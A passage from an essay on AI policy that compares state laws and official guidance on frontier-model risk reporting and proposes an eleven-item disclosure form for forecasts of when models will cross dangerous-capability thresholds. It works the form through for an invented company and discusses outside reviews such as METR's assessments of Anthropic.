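California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses capability thresholds. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require companies to forecast when their models will reach a threshold, and it sets no rules for how to present forecasts they choose to publish.

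The provision most likely to cover a bad forecast is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The invented company had a respectable reason for leaving out its newest model, because its test had few tasks hard enough to measure that model. A prosecutor would struggle to show that the forecast of year 5.60 was unreasonable, even though the company had seen two earlier dates.

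California also lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could harm security. Companies must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers then at least know that something is missing. But a company that never mentions its quadratic hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

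New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that large developers must then publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement covers how developers fit trends to their capability results.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and may give outsiders more access. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could find the two earlier dates. But an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own framework would have little reason to look for them, unless the framework committed the company to forecasting in a particular way.

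### Official guidance on statistics

Government measurement bodies have concentrated on individual test results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of a voluntary guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and invited comments until March 31, 2026. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices for such tests as "only beginning to emerge".

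A second NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends calculating error bars with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. Evaluators can use it to separate uncertainty about an AI model's score on a fixed set of questions from uncertainty about how that AI model would do on similar questions.

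In the earlier example of ten runs on 100 questions, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points if the questions are a sample from a larger pool, but only 1.3 if only those 100 questions matter. A company that reported the smaller figure when its readers needed the larger one would have error bars about half as wide as they should be.

In their NIST report, Keller and colleagues want evaluators to state their statistical model and its assumptions, and in some cases to report results from more than one model. Forecasters could do the same when choosing between a straight line and a quadratic, but the report is about estimating benchmark performance, not extending a trend beyond the newest AI model.

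NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, left that step out of its July guide to good practice, stating that "interpretation of results is also not in scope". The guide also leaves out tests of AI agents on long tasks, which supply the data for time-horizon forecasts, and refers readers to other guides for those.

### What each set of rules would reveal

The table compares the rules on the choices that changed the invented company's forecast in earlier sections. It omits the NIST and NAAIMES guides, which cover individual tests, and treats REFORMS as if it applied to scaling curves.

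| Would readers learn about… | Li and colleagues | REFORMS | STREAM | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models behind the curve | Yes | Yes | Only the model under test | No | No |
| Exclusions | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Only test questions left out | No | No |
| Smoothing | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Other curves tried | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty | Optional | Yes | Test scores only | Yes, for the date | No |
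| Backtest | Optional | Yes, a test on held-out data | No | No | No |
| Outside access | Whether code and checkpoints are open | Data and code | Outside attestation for withheld details | Unredacted framework for the regulator | Extent of outside evaluators' role |

AI developers have no legal duty to follow the rules that would reveal the most about a fitted curve, and the rules with legal backing reveal the least. This is partly because the rules serve different purposes. Li and colleagues wrote theirs for researchers who want to reproduce a result, while lawmakers wanted companies to have a safety plan and follow it. Legislators may also have had good reason to leave statistical methods out of the law, since those methods change faster than statutes. As a result, the invented company could publish its forecast of year 5.60 in both Europe and California without mentioning the model it dropped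 or the quadratic.

In late 2026, some companies disclosed more than these rules required. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves, and Anthropic let METR study its internal evidence. But OpenAI did not disclose how much compute went into its models, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's published assessment.

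## What a report of dangerous-capability scaling should disclose

A useful disclosure standard has to cover every choice that moved the invented company's date, and the eleven items below do. The list is a new proposal that no regulator or standards body has adopted, but each item comes from an existing practice.

| Item | Where the idea comes from | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question and threshold, fixed in advance | Trial registries; McCaslin and colleagues | A threshold that moves after the results come in |
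| 2. Every model tested or excluded, with reasons | CONSORT; Besiroglu and colleagues | Dropping an inconvenient point |
| 3. Scores, with task counts, repeats and elicitation effort | Miller; McCaslin and colleagues | Noise or a better test setup that looks like progress |
| 4. Axis definitions | Li and colleagues | Units or dates that change the apparent trend |
| 5. Raw points beside any smoothed line | Porian and colleagues | False smoothness |
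| 6. Every curve tried, with its crossing date | Latimer; Steegen and colleagues | Picking the curve with the convenient date |
| 7. A prediction interval and what it omits | CONSORT; the European code | A date that looks exact |
| 8. A backtest | Choshen and colleagues | A curve that fits well but predicts badly |
| 9. The distance extrapolated | More and colleagues; SAMPL | A long guess that looks like a measurement |
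| 10. Past forecasts, with their scores | Marin | Forgotten misses |
| 11. Data and code, public or with an auditor | Kapoor and colleagues | Errors that only a recalculation can find |

All the entries belong in one document. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) gives a company no credit for details it published elsewhere, because readers could easily miss them.

### The question, the models and the scores

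A report should give each threshold as a score on a named version of a test, and state when the company chose it and who keeps the record of that choice. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a hypothetical company registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would only lead to more tests.

The entry also needs a rule for close results, such as Anthropic's private estimate that AI was speeding up its research just under twofold. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. Anthropic could have avoided this dispute by deciding beforehand how to treat an estimate whose range included 2.

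The list of models should include unreleased ones, under code names if necessary. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Adding them also weakened the argument that the whole change was a one-off jump. If a curve combines several developers, the report should name the developer for each point, because nostalgebraist showed that a bend in an industry-wide curve can come from one company.

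A report should mark missing results as missing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. On a capability test, the same mistake would record a task the model never attempted as a failure. METR concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, although METR agreed with the claim based on later evidence.

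Elicitation can change a score as much as a new model does. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also has more computing resources and is scored on the best of five attempts. If a company tested its older models under the standard conditions and its newest under the last set, its curve would rise by about 16 points even if the models had not improved. An adequate entry gives the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the tools and the computing limit, and marks where any of these changed.

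The axis entry covers units, transformations and what the dates mean. The invented company plots release dates. If it finishes each model three months before release, its staff can use the model, and a thief can steal it, before the plotted date. Plotting completion dates would then move the point where the straight line reaches the threshold from year 5.24 to year 4.99, just before the safeguards are ready at year 5.0.

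A smoothed line is acceptable if every measurement is visible beneath it and the entry gives the smoothing method, the window, and the crossing date calculated without smoothing. Fitted lines can also influence how readers interpret the data, and dprkay removed them from METR's chart of Anthropic's progress because of a concern that they framed the data too strongly.

### Curves, ranges and past performance

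For each curve the analysts tried, including those they rejected, the form should include the equation, the number of fitted values, the closeness of fit and the crossing date. It should also include a sentence explaining what would have to be true for the curve to be right. For example, if OpenAI was merely catching up on pretraining, as gw suggests, its recent pace is a temporary burst and needs a different curve than a lasting change would.

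The interval entry should state the confidence level, whether the range covers the next model's result or only the trend line, and which errors it omits. For example, METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, its framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. An interval calculated from the answers would reflect only the small sample and omit the other two problems.

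A backtest should cover about as much time as the real forecast, since the invented company's line missed by about three times as much over 18 months as over six. The entry should also show how the crossing date has moved, so that readers are less surprised if it moves again. Refitting the line after each release from year 2 onwards gives crossing dates of year 6.22, 5.60, 5.60 and 5.24, so the forecast has moved almost a year earlier in 18 months.

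The distance entry needs one figure for time and another for how far the forecast goes beyond the abilities anyone has tested, because even a short-term forecast can go far beyond them. A company that has published forecasts before should give their dates, intervals and outcomes. One that hasn't should say so and make a prediction that others can check soon.

A report discloses enough data if an outsider can use it to recalculate the crossing date. If the data must stay private, an auditor should recalculate the date and publish the result with a description of the material used.

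### The completed form

Suppose the company's test has 120 tasks, only six of which take people more than eight hours. The company recorded its threshold with an outside evaluator in year 3. It has also trained one model that it has neither released nor tested.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Question | When will a released model reach y = 12, or 68 hours of human work, at 50% success? Threshold recorded at year 3; curve not chosen in advance |
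| 2. Models | Eight released every six months from year 0, scoring 1.0, 2.4, 2.6, 4.1, 4.5, 6.3, 6.9 and 8.9; none excluded. Without the two oldest, the line crosses at 4.96; without the newest, 5.60; without all three, 5.30. One unreleased model not tested |
| 3. Scores | 120 tasks, eight attempts each, same tools and computing limit for every model. 95% interval for the newest model: 7.7 to 11.4, which would put the crossing between 5.67 and 4.55 |
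| 4. Axes | Base-2 logarithm of task length in minutes; date of public release |
| 5. Smoothing | None in the main fit. Three-point averages give 5.33 |
| 6. Curves | Line 5.24; quadratic 4.57; bend at year 2, 4.74; best-fitting bend, 4.28; one-off jump 5.08; shrinking doubling times 4.35; S-curve with ceiling 13, 5.80; S-curve with ceiling 11, never |
| 7. Interval | Year 4.52 to 6.14 (95%, for a single new model, around the line). Omits a change of trend, errors shared by all the task times, and the gap between tests and real work |
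| 8. Backtest | Average miss 0.54 doublings over six months; 1.6 too low over 18 months. Earlier crossing dates: 6.22, 5.60, 5.60 |
| 9. Distance | 1.74 years past the newest model, half the length of the record; 3.1 doublings above the highest score |
| 10. Past forecasts | None published. To be scored at year 4.0: y = 9.4, 80% interval 8.5 to 10.2 |
| 11. Data and code | All scores in row 2; tasks and code with the outside evaluator |

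A reader can reproduce every straight-line date from the second row with a calculator. In the tenth row, the company predicts that its next model will manage tasks about 11 hours long, with a range of 6 to 20 hours. It will have to score that prediction within six months.

### The decision a reader would take

A reader who saw only the straight line would expect the safeguards at year 5.0 and the crossing about three months later, so keeping the current release schedule would look reasonable.

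The form gives enough information to calculate the chance that each of the next three models will be over the threshold.

| Release | Chance on the straight line | Chance on the quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Year 4.0 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Year 4.5 | 2% | 40% |
| Year 5.0 | 24% | 85% |

Both curves support going ahead with the model due at year 4.0. The model due at year 4.5 is harder to judge, because it would come out six months before the safeguards and its risk depends mostly on which curve is right, which eight data points can't settle. Testing the year 4.0 model will help, since the line predicts a score of 9.4 for it and the quadratic predicts 10.2. A careful company would decide now to hold back the year 4.5 model if it tests too close to the threshold, and would improve security before finishing it. On either curve, the safeguards would have to be finished on schedule for the year 5.0 model.

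The early end of the interval, year 4.52, is close to the quadratic's date and not far from the bend's 4.74. These dates all come from the same eight scores, so their closeness is not independent evidence that they are right. The two earlier dates, 4.28 from the best-fitting bend and 4.35 from shrinking doubling times, depend on much stronger assumptions. Year 4.5 is therefore a sensible date to plan for, though it is not the earliest possible one.

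Planning for the early end can be right even if the company thinks the crossing will probably come later. Suppose each month over the threshold without safeguards does harm C, and each month of finished but unneeded safeguards costs c. Finishing a month later saves c if the models are still below the threshold, and does harm C if they are above it. With p as the chance that they are above it, the two balance when

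p × C = (1 − p) × c, or p = c / (C + c)

If a month without safeguards is as bad as a month of idle safeguards, p is 50% and the safeguards should be ready by year 5.24. If it is nine times as bad, p is 10%, which the line's prediction band puts at year 4.80. Planning for year 4.52, where p is 2.5%, implies that a month without safeguards is 39 times as bad.

A ratio of 39 seems modest for help with a biological weapon, but it would be excessive for a nuisance such as slightly better spam. The ratio is a judgement about harm that statisticians can't make for the company, so it should stay out of the forecast. The company should publish the full range of dates, then explain which one it plans around and why. Toxicologists separate these steps in much the same way.

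The hypothetical company can't have its safeguards ready by year 4.52. For now, acting on the early end of the range means being ready to delay one release by six months.

### A minimum set and a full set

Some developers will not complete all eleven items for every chart. A minimum set could consist of the threshold, the number of models tested and excluded, the raw scores, the dates from at least a line and a quadratic, a prediction interval with its omissions, and the distance extrapolated. For the invented company, a table of the eight scores and this paragraph would be enough:

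> We tested eight models released over 3.5 years and excluded none. One unreleased model is untested. A straight-line fit reaches our 68-hour threshold at year 5.24, and a quadratic fit reaches it at year 4.57. If the straight-line trend continues, the 95% range for when a new model reaches the threshold is year 4.52 to 6.14. This range does not account for changes in the trend or errors in our task times. The straight-line date is 1.74 years after the release of our newest tested model. Our safeguards will be ready at year 5.0.

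The full set adds elicitation details, the remaining curves, the backtest, the record of past forecasts, and access to the data and code. A company should have to report the full set when any date in the minimum set falls before its safeguards are ready, or when it uses a forecast to justify postponing those safeguards. Here, the quadratic's 4.57 would trigger the full set. A company whose earliest date was ten years away could report only the minimum set.

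STREAM allows half credits, so a company could earn half credit on every criterion and still leave out the one number that mattered. Requiring a few items in full seems better for forecasts.

### Trade secrets

Developers have a fair point that even a plain chart can help their competitors. gw estimated from the labels on OpenAI's loss chart that two of OpenAI's models were five to six months apart, which is long enough for one of its largest training runs. dprkay noticed that two unnamed models on METR's chart had the same dates as public Anthropic models, and inferred that the unnamed models were different checkpoints of the public ones. A rival's staff could presumably infer more. If disclosure speeds up the whole industry, everyone has less time to prepare, so secrecy can have a safety benefit as well as a commercial one.

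Compute budgets and training methods are sensitive, but a company doesn't need to reveal them to plot its forecast against dates or to report exclusions, other curves and past misses. A company worried about disclosing exact scores could publish how far each one falls below the threshold and give the scale only to its auditor.

OpenAI voluntarily accepted some of this commercial disadvantage. Its chief scientist, quoted by Mowshowitz, acknowledged that the loss curve gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's curve, which he described as responding in kind. Naam wants companies to compete this way, in a transparency "race to the top". Disclosure also puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its rivals disclose the same things, which is an argument for a common rule.

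Confidential review is the main alternative for information that remains secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists private material that includes an internal review of Anthropic's report, some results from monitoring for faster AI research, and the questions in the staff survey. A similar private annex could hold the task results and code behind a forecast.

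Readers of a confidential review must trust the reviewer's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers should only have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying. They should see enough evidence to reach their own view on difficult scientific questions and to tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time rule out complete openness. In one recent investigation, METR published its methodology but not its prompts or code.

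Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works from a building that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

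Funding is less of a problem. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's criticism of the February risk report also shows that it will publish unwelcome findings. But companies can still revoke its access, and only a contract or a law could fix that. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least not depend on the company's consent.

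Until auditors have a legal right of access, the form should state the terms on which they worked. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provide a good model in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions during publication. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration included a similar statement about its redactions, which were much heavier.

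### Hazardous detail

Detailed test reports could also help attackers, who could use a list of the weapons-related tasks a model completed to choose what to try and a crossing date to decide when to start.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave hazardous task details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then adds a statement to the report. Their sample question about modifying a pathogen omits the pathogen and the procedure but still shows the task's difficulty. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their evaluations with such institutes. A forecast needs even less hazardous material than a test report, because readers can judge the size of an error bar from the number of questions without seeing the questions themselves.

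Whether to withhold the forecast date is a harder question, because the report exists to provide it. If publishing the date at once would be dangerous, the company could tell the government immediately and the public later. The delay needs a fixed limit, perhaps six months. Otherwise a company could keep an embarrassing forecast private for as long as its safeguards were behind schedule, which is when outsiders most need to know.

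### Cost, box-ticking and gaming

Safety teams often work to tight release schedules, and filling out a form takes time away from testing. Retesting old models with new tools costs money, and some of those models may no longer be available. Outside review is also expensive. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks of work.

Most of the entries require far less than that, because a company that has fitted a curve already has the data and knows what it excluded and which other fits it tried. STREAM, which covers more of the testing process, comes with a three-page template, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria. Consistent retesting and outside review are the expensive items, so they belong in the full set. If a company can't retest an old model, it can mark the point as measured under different conditions.

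Time pressure is one reason to use the form. McCaslin and colleagues say that safety teams have sometimes had only hours or days to interpret results before a release, and they ask companies to report how long their teams had. If a team has no time to fit a second curve, it probably has no time to think about the first one either.

A more serious worry is that companies will complete the form without telling readers anything useful. This worry is reasonable because medical authors with a tailored CONSORT checklist still left out about half of the relevant items. A company could write "we considered several curves and the results were broadly consistent" and claim to have met item 6.

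McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague criteria with specific ones. For example, they preferred to ask whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key rather than how the company developed the test. They also had five people score two model reports using a late draft of the criteria, to see whether different reviewers reached similar results. A forecasting form allows a stricter check, because an outsider can repeat the calculation if the entry is as specific as "quadratic, three fitted values, year 4.57" rather than "broadly consistent".

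Companies might also fill in the form with real analyses chosen to mislead. They could choose a rigid curve because it gives a narrow interval, stop testing models that seem likely to score too high, or add poorly fitting curves that cross the threshold late. Planning around the early end of the interval would give companies more reason to narrow it.

A fixed core removes some of this freedom. If every company has to report a line and a quadratic fitted to all its tested models, the hypothetical company can add ten late-crossing curves without changing the 4.57. An auditor who can see the log of test runs can look for missing models, and scores for past forecasts penalise intervals that were too narrow. None of this would catch fabricated measurements. Volkswagen, one of the corporate cases that McCaslin and colleagues cite, manipulated its emissions tests. Catching that kind of fraud requires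 someone outside the company to run the tests.

### Too few models

Some critics would reject the interval altogether, because eight related models are not a random sample. A "95%" range calculated from them could make a guess look scientific, and it might be more honest to say that nobody knows.

The standard formula does allow for the small number of points. Its multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.447 with eight models, but 12.7 with three. In the company's backtest, even the 80% interval from the first three models spanned a 45-fold range of task lengths. But the formula doesn't allow for the models' shared history or the chance that the trend will change, so the report has to state these omissions alongside the interval and include the dates from other curves. With fewer than five models, a company should probably give the date from each curve and no interval.

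Ignoring small samples can also make forecasts worse. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, notes that the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 first appeared in only six data points. Later data confirmed it. A forecaster who dismissed those six points would have kept using the slower trend, though one who trusted them completely would have been right partly by luck. A report could have warned readers about the faster pace, without claiming it would last, by publishing a forecast date for each trend with a wide interval around both.
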